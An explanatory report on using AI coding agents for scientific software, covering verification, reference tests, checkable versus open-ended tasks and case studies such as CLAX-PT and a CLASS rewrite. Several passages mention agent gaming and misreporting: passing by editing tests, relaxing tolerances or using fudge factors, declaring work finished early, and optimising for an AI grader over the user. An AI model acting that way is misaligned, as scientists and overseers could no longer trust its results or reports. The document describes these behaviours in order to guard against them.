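# Checkable tasks and architectural judgement in AI-assisted scientific software

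## Research software, coding agents and reference tests

Research software is code that people write to do research, including simulations, statistical analyses, scripts that clean data, and the chains of commands that join them up. *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software* defines it as code created during the research process or for a research purpose. An operating system or general library that a scientist merely uses is instead "software in research". Programs range from a page of Python to climate models of several hundred thousand lines. Scientists write much of this code themselves, often with little training in software engineering.

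Scientists now use language models to help write research software. The simplest way is to ask a chatbot for a fragment of code and paste it in. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps, so a scientist may see little of the code until it is finished.

A payroll program is correct if it does what the employer specified, but a landslide simulation must also move the earth roughly as a real slope would. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, an account of supervising an agent that built a galaxy-clustering program called CLAX-PT, the cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen (2026) defines correctness in this field as agreement with physical law. By that definition, code can compile and pass its tests and still be incorrect.

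Running without error falls much further short. Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, describe using an agent to speed up r.avaflow, a published simulator of mass flows, under the rule that the faster version must match the old output bit for bit. Some differences would not go away, and they led to a fault in the original. The program read two quantities in its friction formula before anything had set them. Usually this did no harm. But when the leftover contents of memory were infinite or not a number at all, the error spread to the whole grid cell, and a later safeguard quietly set that cell to zero. In one production run the front of the flow lost cells at every step. After two simulated minutes the flow covered 13 percent fewer cells than it should have, and after thirty minutes its depth was off by up to 33 metres in places. The program never crashed and its output looked plausible.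 (Liu and colleagues kept no transcripts, so the agent's share of the detective work rests on their own account.)

Such faults are an old problem. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies from before 2013 and found reports of retracted papers and of geoscience packages that gave reasonable but essentially different results. It also cites scientists who believed they had to change the physics in a model, then found that the cause was a small coding fault.

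### Verification and validation

Computational scientists distinguish verification, "solving the equations right", from validation, "solving the right equations", in the phrasing that Roache (1998) takes from Boehm and Blottner. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives fuller definitions based on two kinds of model. The conceptual model is the mathematics (equations, material laws, initial conditions and boundary conditions), and the computerised model is the program. Verification checks whether the program accurately represents the developer's conceptual model and its solution, without comparing either to the real world. Validation assesses how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses", so a model that is good enough for a steel beam may be useless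 for a microchip.

The meaning of "verification" varies between fields. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) uses "code verification" more narrowly, for checking whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms. In software quality assurance, "verification" means checking that software meets its stated requirements. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) have to use both senses in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. Here, "verification" has the meaning used by Oberkampf and colleagues.

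Heat flow makes a good small example. The standard equation is

ρc ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + f

where T is temperature, ρ density, c specific heat, k thermal conductivity and f any heat generated inside the body. The equation rests on Fourier's law, by which heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to k and to the steepness of the temperature gradient.

A tester can verify a program that solves the heat equation by running it on a case with a known answer. One such case is a square plate of side 1 with constant conductivity, edges at zero temperature, no internal heating, and a starting temperature of sin(πx) sin(πy), which is a single smooth hump. The hump keeps its shape and shrinks by the factor exp(−2π²αt), where α = k/ρc. A program can only approximate this solution, because it works on a grid of spacing h and in time steps of length Δt. But for the simplest scheme, the grid solution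 is also known exactly, since each step multiplies the hump by 1 − (8αΔt/h²) sin²(πh/2). If the program's output differs from the grid solution by more than rounding error, the code contains a mistake. The difference between the grid solution and the true one comes from the grid and time steps, and it should fall to about a quarter whenever h is halved and Δt is quartered.

Liu and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a two-dimensional heat program. The coding error was between 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error and about as small as a computer can make it. The measured rates of convergence were 2.002, 1.992 and 1.998, close to the rate of 2 that corresponds to the fourfold shrinkage.

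Heat in a particular object may not obey the heat equation. In *When heat goes astray*, Elhajhasan, Trukhan and colleagues (2026) heated thin membranes made mostly of gallium nitride, a semiconductor, with one laser and mapped the temperature with a second. If Fourier's law held, the heated spot would be the hottest and the temperature would fall steadily away from it. But on hexagons about four micrometres across, hung from narrow beams, the rim reached about 970 kelvin, much hotter than the heated centre. The team's simulation of the experiment, using the heat equation with a constant conductivity, produced no hot rim. Letting the conductivity vary with temperature brought the peak temperature closer to the measurements but did not reproduce the temperature profile.

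They then switched to the Boltzmann transport equation, which follows phonons, the lattice vibrations that carry most of the heat in such a material, and allows some of them to fly across the membrane and give up their energy at the edge. Simulations with it produced the hot rim and the cooler patches where the beams join the hexagon, but the match is only qualitative. The simulated phonons had to travel more than 32 micrometres between collisions for the rim to become much hotter than the centre, whereas the size of the hexagon suggests that about two micrometres should be enough. The team attributes the mismatch to simplifications in its model. The case against the heat equation is still strong here, so a flawless program for solving that equation would pass every verification test but predict the wrong temperature pattern for this membrane.

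### Testing without a known answer

A test needs something to compare the output with, which software engineers call an oracle. In this report, an oracle test compares a program's output with a trusted answer at chosen inputs. A clerk can work out the trusted answer for payroll by hand, but scientists often write a program because nobody has the answer. About 30 percent of the studies that Kanewala and Bieman reviewed reported difficulties of this kind. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) describes the same problem in a field where researchers use calculation to explore new ideas and methods. They don't know the result precisely in advance, so the best available check may be whether a computed property resembles that of well-known materials in the same class.

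Scientists make do with substitutes. The table sets out four of those in Kanewala and Bieman's review, applied to heat flow.

| Substitute | In the heat-flow case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | The shrinking hump on a square plate | Exists only for simple cases |
| Independently written program | An established heat solver | A disagreement does not reveal which program is wrong, and both may share a mistake |
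| Experiment | The laser-heated membrane | A mismatch may come from the code or from the model, and measurements are costly |
| Known relation between outputs | With constant k, doubling all sources, starting temperatures and edge temperatures doubles every temperature | Someone has to think of the relation, and a wrong program may satisfy it too |

The review found no studies that measured how well the first three of these catch subtle faults.

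A test oracle needs a tolerance because two correct programs seldom agree to the last digit. Liu and colleagues tested their own checking program by planting ten defects. It caught six on the first pass, and three of the four misses came from errors in how they had planted the defects. The fourth was a real failure of the checker. A run had silently dropped from double to single precision, and the checker had loosened its tolerance to match. Testing the checker only on correct code would not have revealed this flaw.

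For work with agents, the usual substitute is a reference code, an established program whose output counts as correct. Its great practical advantage over an experiment is that it can produce answers for any number of inputs, and for intermediate steps as well as final results. But agreement shows only that the two programs give the same numbers at the inputs someone tried. If the reference solves the wrong equations for the purpose at hand, a faithful copy does too, so matching it helps with verification but provides little validation. Testers also tend to use one standard set of inputs, the fiducial point, and a close match there does not guarantee a match at other settings.

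Many researchers who use AI tools don't run an oracle test. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 506 written accounts from a mid-2025 survey, nearly all by people in the United States. Each account described one task and how the respondent judged the result. Respondents mentioned running the code in 52.8 percent of accounts, comparing the output with an earlier result or benchmark in 7.5 percent, automated tests in 2.8 percent and review by another person in 2 percent. Their confidence in their own checking was not reliably associated with the kind of checking they reported. The figures cover only what people chose to write down, and most respondents used ChatGPT rather than an agent, so the figures are a poor guide to current practice with agents. They do show that some scientists were used to doing little checking when agents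 arrived.

### How an agent works on a scientific program

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a working routine for agents, based on having an agent rewrite CLASS, a standard cosmology code. Nguyen's routine for CLAX-PT is much the same. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Work begins with an instructions file in the project's main folder that lists what to build, how accurate the result must be and which rules apply. Mishra-Sharma asked for agreement with CLASS to 0.1 percent because CLASS and its main alternative, CAMB, agree with each other to about that level. The agent reads the file at the start and may revise it as it works.

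The agent then takes up a task and edits the code. In Nguyen's project, the tests existed before the code because the reference program had already generated the correct output for each function. The agent runs the program and the tests and reads the results. If the numbers disagree with the reference, it looks for the cause, edits the code again and reruns both. Everything it reads takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, so Nguyen capped the test output at ten lines for a pass and twenty for a failure, and sent the details to separate files.

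After each piece of work, the agent adds an entry to a progress log. A useful entry records the accuracy reached and what failed, for instance that one method for solving a differential equation broke down and another replaced it. The agent then commits the change, which means saving a labelled snapshot in a version-control system such as Git. Mishra-Sharma suggests a rule that the agent run the tests before every commit and never commit code that breaks a previously passing test. The snapshots let a person follow progress remotely and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong.

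Each new session starts with no memory of the last, so the agent has to resume from the instructions, the log and the code. The log should include failed approaches, because otherwise the agent tries them again in later sessions. Agents also sometimes stop early and declare the job finished. One remedy is a simple outer loop that sends the agent back to work, up to a set number of times, until it confirms that it has met the target.

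The routine depends on the comparison with the reference. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested only at the fiducial point, which left it much less able to catch bugs. An agent could also pass by changing the test. Liu and colleagues propose that a job should count as completed only after a task-specific correctness check, that the criteria should be stored where the agent cannot edit them, and that an agent must not succeed by relaxing an error tolerance or leaving out a required calculation. Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory go further for a code that simulates how tritium moves through fusion-reactor materials. Every commit must state how much AI was involved, the repository keeps a readable log of each session, and an independent human must review the change. One of their reasons is that similar models may write both the code and its tests, and could make the same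 mistake in each.

### Architecture and parameter error

Here, "architecture" means the structure of a scientific calculation: which quantities a program computes, in what order, and which dependences it can express. It does not refer to the design of the language model that wrote the program, although in writing about AI the word usually means the design of a neural network.

MathWorks' demonstration *Heat Transfer Problem with Temperature-Dependent Properties* illustrates the distinction. It simulates a block with a slot cut through it, warmed from one side, first with a constant conductivity of 1 and then with a conductivity of 0.3 + 0.003T, which rises with temperature. After five seconds the two temperature maps differ only slightly, but there is a large difference in how the temperature at the far edge changes over time. It settles by about three seconds in the first simulation and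 is only beginning to level off at five in the second.

Suppose the real block is the second kind, but the program has room for only one constant k. Lowering k from 1 would slow the heat down and close part of the gap, but not all of it, because k needs to be low where the block is cold and high where it is hot. This is an architectural misfit, a program structure that cannot represent the target physics at any setting of its coefficients. If the program does allow k to vary, but someone has typed 0.03 instead of 0.003, the problem is a parameter error, a wrong coefficient, unit or convention in a structure that would give the right answer once the mistake was corrected.

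Whether a program is a misfit depends on the target. The varying-k program suits the block but fails on the gallium nitride membrane, since no choice of conductivity in the heat equation makes the rim hotter than the heated centre. Whether a misfit shows up also depends on what one checks. A loose test of the temperatures at five seconds might pass the constant-k program, and a stricter test would show only that some numbers were off, as it would for a mistyped coefficient. Nguyen distinguishes a structure incompatible with the physics from one that merely has the wrong parameters, and a failing oracle test does not by itself tell a programmer which of these problems the program has.

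A scientist who hands such a program to an agent is asking it to turn equations into code, find mistyped coefficients, choose which equation to solve, and notice when no coefficients will work. Which of these jobs can scientists leave to an agent, and how would they know?

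## Well-specified tasks and checkable results

Whether a scientist can leave a task to an agent depends partly on two properties that people often confuse. A task is well specified if its description determines what to build and leaves no scientific choice open. It is checkable if someone can judge, with little effort and independently of whoever produced the result, whether the result is right. Mishra-Sharma's rewrite of CLASS had both properties, so its success does not show which one the agent needed. The table gives an example of each combination.

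| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Description settles what to build | A C compiler, with an existing compiler to test against | A formula to copy from a paper, with no reference output |
| Description leaves it open | A proof of a famous conjecture, with a proof checker | The choice of a physical model |

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. The C language has a written standard, large collections of test programs and a trusted open-source compiler, GCC. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a new C compiler. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000, and the resulting 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Work on the kernel stalled at first because every agent ran into the same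 bug and they overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the error was in the files compiled by the new compiler, and moving more of them to GCC narrowed down its location. GCC therefore helped to locate errors as well as detect them. The new compiler's output was less efficient, even with all optimisations on, than GCC's with optimisations off.

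Copying a formula from a paper may leave just as little to decide, but the result is hard to check if the paper gives no numerical results and no other program computes the formula. Code that drops a factor of two will still compile, run and produce a smooth curve. A scientist can check the units and try a case simple enough to work out by hand. To check further, someone has to derive or transcribe the formula again, which may take longer than the agent took to write the code.

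Choosing a physical model can be neither well specified nor checkable. The request "Simulate the heating of this membrane" does not specify whether to use the heat equation or the Boltzmann transport equation. Even after Elhajhasan and colleagues chose the Boltzmann equation, they had no clear criterion for accepting the result, because their simulation matched the measurements only qualitatively.

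### Invention under a strict check

A famous conjecture specifies exactly what must be proved but gives no guidance on how to prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from known zeros at the negative even numbers, the function is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The statement is short, but for 167 years nobody found a proof.

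On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People can accept such a proof without reading all 17 million lines, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish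 line".

Another result from 2026 shows more plainly that an answer can be much harder to find than to check. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a certain determinant of the derivatives of a map built from polynomials is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking such a counterexample only requires multiplying out the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

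A checkable task can demand as much invention as any other, and these results do not fit a division of labour in which agents do the routine work and people do the creative work. However, a proof checker such as Lean does not test for understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

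### Requests that leave choices open

A request for a simulation can look well specified when it is not. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes JutulGPT, an agent that combines OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with JutulDarcy, a program that simulates fluids moving through porous rock. JutulDarcy completes a run only if mass is conserved to within set tolerances and the solver converges. A completed run therefore checks the numerical solution, but not whether the model is the one the user had in mind.

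The team asked for an oil reservoir one kilometre square and 50 metres thick, in three layers, bent into a dome, with water injected at the four corners for ten years. The agent asked about porosity, viscosity and other missing details before it wrote any code, and the final model ran on a grid of 300,000 cells. The agent then wrote three descriptions of that model: instructions meant to recreate it exactly, a technical report with equations, and a journal-style paragraph. Three new agents each received one description and nothing else. All three models ran to the end and produced plausible flow, but none was the same as the original.

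The model rebuilt from the instructions had the right geometry and wells but different rock properties. Both programs used the same random seed, but the original program drew all the permeabilities in a layer and then all the porosities, while the new one drew a permeability and a porosity for each cell in turn. As a result, the same sequence of random numbers was assigned to different cells and properties.

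The technical report gave no relation between density and pressure, so the new agent assumed constant densities. The fluids in the original were compressible, but only because the first agent's code relied on one of the simulator's defaults; nobody had chosen this. The difference changed the flow greatly. With constant densities, the heavier water sank quickly beneath the oil and ran along the permeable bottom layer in sharp fronts. In the original, the difference in density was smaller at reservoir pressure, and the water advanced in a mixed, patchy pattern.

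The journal paragraph wrongly stated that the densities in the model it summarised were constant. The agent that worked from it also moved the three producing wells into a symmetric layout and used different formulas for the dome and the undulating layers. The different formulas changed the reservoir's volume and therefore the amount of water, because the request was to inject exactly as much as the pores could hold.

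JutulGPT logs only the assumptions it makes explicitly, so the log could not include the choice of compressible fluids, which the agent had never considered. Lie and colleagues suggest a checklist of everything that a given set-up leaves to the simulator's defaults, with each item either logged or put to the user.

People leave the same gaps. Lie and colleagues cite a benchmark for underground carbon dioxide storage in which 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed description. A later comparison found that the teams' unreported set-up choices affected the results at least as much as their documented computational choices. A better model will not necessarily close such gaps, because the missing information is in the user's head. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), giving an impression from use rather than a measurement, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that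 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

### How strong the check is

Checks differ in how large a mistake must be before they catch it. The strictest check requires the new output to match the reference byte for byte. This rule exposed the fault in r.avaflow because every difference had to be explained. It suits changes that should not affect the arithmetic. For other work it is usually too strict, because computers round after each operation, and a correct program can fail if it adds the same numbers in a different order. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

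Testing for agreement within a tolerance avoids this problem, but it misses any error smaller than the tolerance. A test with a tolerance of 0.1 percent will not reveal that a program neglects an effect of 0.05 percent. Whether this matters depends on the precision of the measurements that scientists will compare with the program's results.

Two correct programs that use random numbers may disagree in every value, so a tester has to compare their statistics. In the reservoir rebuilt from the instructions, for example, the least permeable layer has 100,000 cells, whose permeabilities should have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 millidarcies. Two correct versions will typically differ by about 30 × √2, or 42, in any one cell, but their averages over the layer should differ by only about 30 × √(2/100,000), or 0.13. A gap of 1 between the averages would therefore be strong evidence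 of a mistake. Matching averages don't show that the cells are arranged correctly, though. If the permeable cells formed connected channels, the mean and standard deviation could stay the same while the water took a quite different path.

If there is no reference program, a scientist can test the analysis on simulated data for which the answer is known. The scientist picks parameter values, simulates measurements with realistic noise, and checks whether the analysis recovers those values. Repeating this many times also tests the stated uncertainties. Coverage is the share of stated uncertainty ranges that contain the true value, and for 95 percent ranges it should be about 95 percent. With 100 repetitions the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or about 2 percentage points, so 93 percent coverage is no cause for concern, but 80 percent is. This check catches many faults, but the simulation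 and the analysis usually share their assumptions. For example, a program could perfectly recover the conductivity of the gallium nitride membrane from data simulated with the heat equation, even though the real membrane does not obey that equation.

Expert inspection is the least exact of these checks, because a reader may miss a wrong sign and two readers may disagree, but it can catch the widest range of problems. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or low general quality. Automatic scoring alone would have counted much of this code as a success, so people still have to check what even a strict test does not measure.

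### Why checkable results may favour agents

One explanation is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a test suite or proof checker supplies the score, developers can do this at enormous scale without anyone reading the attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when finding out takes a long time, as it does when a scientist picks a new line of research.

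An unreliable score gives a model less to learn from. Suppose a judge compares two attempts and prefers the better one with probability q. If the preferred attempt scores 1 and the other 0, the better attempt scores q on average and the worse one scores 1 − q, so the model learns from a difference of 2q − 1. That difference is 1 if the judge is always right and 0.2 if it is right 60 percent of the time. More comparisons can average out random mistakes but not a consistent bias. If the judge consistently prefers confident prose, the model will learn to write confident prose. Mowshowitz complains similarly that Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

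The other explanation is that a checker helps an agent while it works. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 50 independent attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. An agent with a checker that recognises success can pick it out, whereas an agent without one has to choose blindly and still has only a 5 percent chance. The real gain is smaller because an agent's attempts are seldom independent, but a failed test also gives the agent information about what to try next. This advantage does not depend on what the developer trained the model to do, so a scientist can create it by building a good test, as Carlini did with GCC.

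Several people stated the general idea in 2025. In April, Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discussed "number-go-up" research. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, borrows the term for problems with a numeric, easily verified output, and adds that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions for verifiability included an objective truth, a fast check that can run on many answers at once, and a score that is graded and not too noisy. In November, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, contrasted ordinary software, which automates what people can specify, with AI, which automates what they can verify. The 2025 statements were arguments from how training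 works, not experiments.

Tests of the idea remain indirect. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may not have seen the same acceleration. A smaller speed-up on such tasks would fit the idea, but Epoch AI did not measure them.

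Evidence also suggests that checkability is only one of several influences on how well models perform. METR (2026) compared time horizons across fields. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon for mathematics was fairly similar to the one for software, but the horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributed to weaknesses such as poor perception. Difficulty of checking does not explain that gap, because it is usually easy to check whether an agent has filled in a form correctly.

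### Evidence of uneven ability

In METR's largest recent comparison, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

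The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individuals differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

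METR also set tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but the graded wording is more informative because it shows a clear improvement from a low start. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

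Real work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam made the estimates by converting a general capability index to METR's scale, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

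Scientific tasks with checkable answers can still be hard. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, uses tasks from scientists' own work in fields from neuroscience to ocean science. Each task has its own tests for grading the results. Version 0.1 has 70 tasks, and each model tried every task three times. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 21.4 percent, while the best open model, GLM 5.3, solved 8.1 percent. These scores are from August 2026 and do not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

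They are also not estimates of how much scientific work an agent can do, because reviewers turned away tasks that leading systems already solved easily. Scientists made 920 proposals, reviewers approved 464, contributors submitted 386 finished tasks, and only 70 were accepted. The organisers attribute this small number to the difficulty of finding tasks that are scientifically interesting, challenging for agents and specified well enough to grade. Much scientific work cannot be graded automatically until someone with expertise puts it into a suitable form.

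Choosing what to work on is harder to check automatically. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a model sees pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept only pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Even after this filtering, a human researcher agreed with the final labels an estimated 77 percent of the time, while Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time.

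Random guessing on the 92 pairs would score 50 percent on average, with a standard error of about 5 points. Fable 5's result is therefore well below the human figure and not clearly above chance. Newer models have not improved on it. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed, but a model with better judgement than theirs should still agree with them more often than chance.

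Two studies that separate choosing a research direction from developing it reached nearly opposite results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in four areas of computing went on to do. The agents were better at finding the directions that a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Resemblance to human work is a debatable standard, since an unusual idea may be a good one, but the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst in blinded expert review. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

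The clearest evidence on the other side is *TasteVal* (2026), in which Opus 5.5 beat a human expert baseline on eight open-ended research tasks. Its results may differ from those of *TASTE* because it measures taste in experiments, where a researcher can change course as results come in. A model that judges proposals on paper never learns how any of them turned out.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The evidence for a gap is good, but it is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because results measured in hours of human work can't be put on the same scale as verdicts such as "borderline above the bar". The rerun of *TASTE* suggests that AI's judgement has not improved while its mathematics has improved quickly, but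 METR's evaluation-design task shows judgement improving within a year.

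## Transcribing equations, locating discrepancies and implementing given algorithms

Nguyen's account of CLAX-PT helps to separate the checkable work in building a scientific program from the judgement, because it lists the main faults and who fixed them. CLAX-PT predicts how strongly galaxies cluster on different scales. It has about 2,100 lines and uses JAX, a Python library that can compute how a program's output changes with its inputs, which speeds up fitting a model to data. The reference code was CLASS-PT, an established C program. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, worked on CLAX-PT for 57 sessions over 12 working days.

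Nguyen supplied the tests, the progress log and two rules. The first rule was that the tests had to cover several sets of cosmological parameters, so that a program tuned to the fiducial point would fail elsewhere. The second was "no fudge factors". Nguyen would treat a miss of even 0.2 percent as a bug and reject any multiplier chosen to make the test pass. When a fault had several plausible causes, Nguyen ran parallel sessions to investigate them.

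The account lists 15 events. The agent resolved ten alone and resolved two more faster with Nguyen's help. The other three needed a physicist: a redesign of the redshift-space calculation, the rejection of a tuned number (0.27), and the formula that replaced it. The twelve easier events were mostly mistakes in copying formulas and methods from CLASS-PT.

### Transcribing equations

The central quantity in CLAX-PT is the power spectrum, P(k), which measures how much the density of matter varies on the length scale that corresponds to the wavenumber k. The simplest prediction for P(k) needs corrections for the way gravity makes dense regions denser, and each correction is an expensive integral. A standard shortcut is to write the simple spectrum as a sum of power laws, cₘk^(νₘ), with complex exponents νₘ. One of the corrections then becomes

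k³ Σₘ Σₙ cₘ cₙ Mₘₙ k^(νₘ + νₙ)

where the matrix M depends only on the exponents, so a program can compute it once and store it.

Half of M mirrors the other half, so a program can store one half and rebuild the rest. Mirrored entries are equal in a symmetric matrix but have opposite imaginary parts in a Hermitian one. According to Nguyen, the calculation needed the Hermitian form and the agent had used the symmetric one. If a stored entry is 1 + 2i, the entry and its mirror image add up to 2 + 4i in a symmetric matrix but to 2 in a Hermitian one. A plot of the final spectrum could still look smooth, and a failed test on it would show only that the numbers were off. Comparing the two programs' matrices entry by entry shows that one half agrees and the other has the wrong sign on every imaginary part.

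The agent had also put the stored entries in the wrong order. It wrote them row by row, whereas the reference used the column-by-column order of LAPACK, a standard library for linear algebra. Half of a three-by-three matrix, including the diagonal, has six entries, and the third is M₂₂ when they are listed by rows but M₃₁ when they are listed by columns.

Another fault in the agent's code was an extra factor of h³. Cosmologists often measure distance in megaparsecs divided by h, where h is the Hubble constant in units of 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and is about 0.67. A power spectrum has units of volume, so converting it involves h³, which is about 0.30. The code multiplied by h³ where it should not have, so the affected results were about 0.30 times their correct size at every k. A test that compares only the shapes of two curves misses this. Taking the ratio of the curves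 reveals the error, because the ratio is the same at every k and its cube root is h.

Nguyen sped up two fixes by noticing that some magnitudes were wrong. According to the paper's text, these fixes corrected the h³ factor and a similar mistake in a term with the coefficient b₄, which was about 2.2 times too large because a wavenumber was in the wrong units. The paper's table of events instead credits the agent alone with the h³ fix and lists Nguyen's help under b₄ and a set of numerical coefficients. The development log did not record who proposed each fix, so the attributions rest largely on memory.

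Those coefficients were exact fractions, which the agent had to find in CLASS-PT's 14,000 lines of C. Transcribing from source code is much easier than transcribing from a paper, because the code has to include every sign, unit and fraction that a paper may leave out.

### Locating discrepancies

Nguyen describes the same procedure for all these fixes. After a test failed, the agent compared intermediate quantities with the reference until it found where the two programs diverged, then corrected the transcription there.

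A fault in the grid spacing shows why the intermediate values matter. Sound waves in the early universe left small wiggles in the power spectrum, which the program separates from the smooth part. To do this, it samples the spectrum at a series of wavenumbers and applies a discrete sine transform, which expresses the samples as a sum of sine waves. The agent had spaced the wavenumbers linearly instead of logarithmically. Five points from 0.01 to 1 are 0.01, 0.26, 0.51, 0.75 and 1 on a linear grid, but 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.32 and 1 on a logarithmic one. The transform runs without error on either set but gives different coefficients. If the original spectrum agrees with the reference but the sampled values do not, the fault must be in the sampling, so there is no need to check the transform or any later step. The agent fixed the spacing on the third day, and because of the log, no later session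 investigated it again.

An agent can narrow the search for an error in a long calculation by checking the halfway values first. If they match the reference, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this halving finds a single error among 16 stages in four comparisons. Mishra-Sharma used this method in the rewrite of CLASS, which predicts the statistical properties of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. CLASS follows photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe, and a small error in how atoms first formed shifts everything computed afterwards. Mishra-Sharma therefore recommends that a single agent work through the chain, with helpers as needed, instead of the many parallel agents that built the C compiler.

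Mishra-Sharma knew the science only in outline and could not have written the program in any reasonable time. Specialists had taken months or years to build similar programs with only some of CLASS's features. Within a few days, Claude Opus 4.6's program agreed with CLASS to better than 1 percent across the main outputs. But the target was 0.1 percent, and the program does not match CLASS acceptably in every regime, so Mishra-Sharma does not consider it ready for production use.

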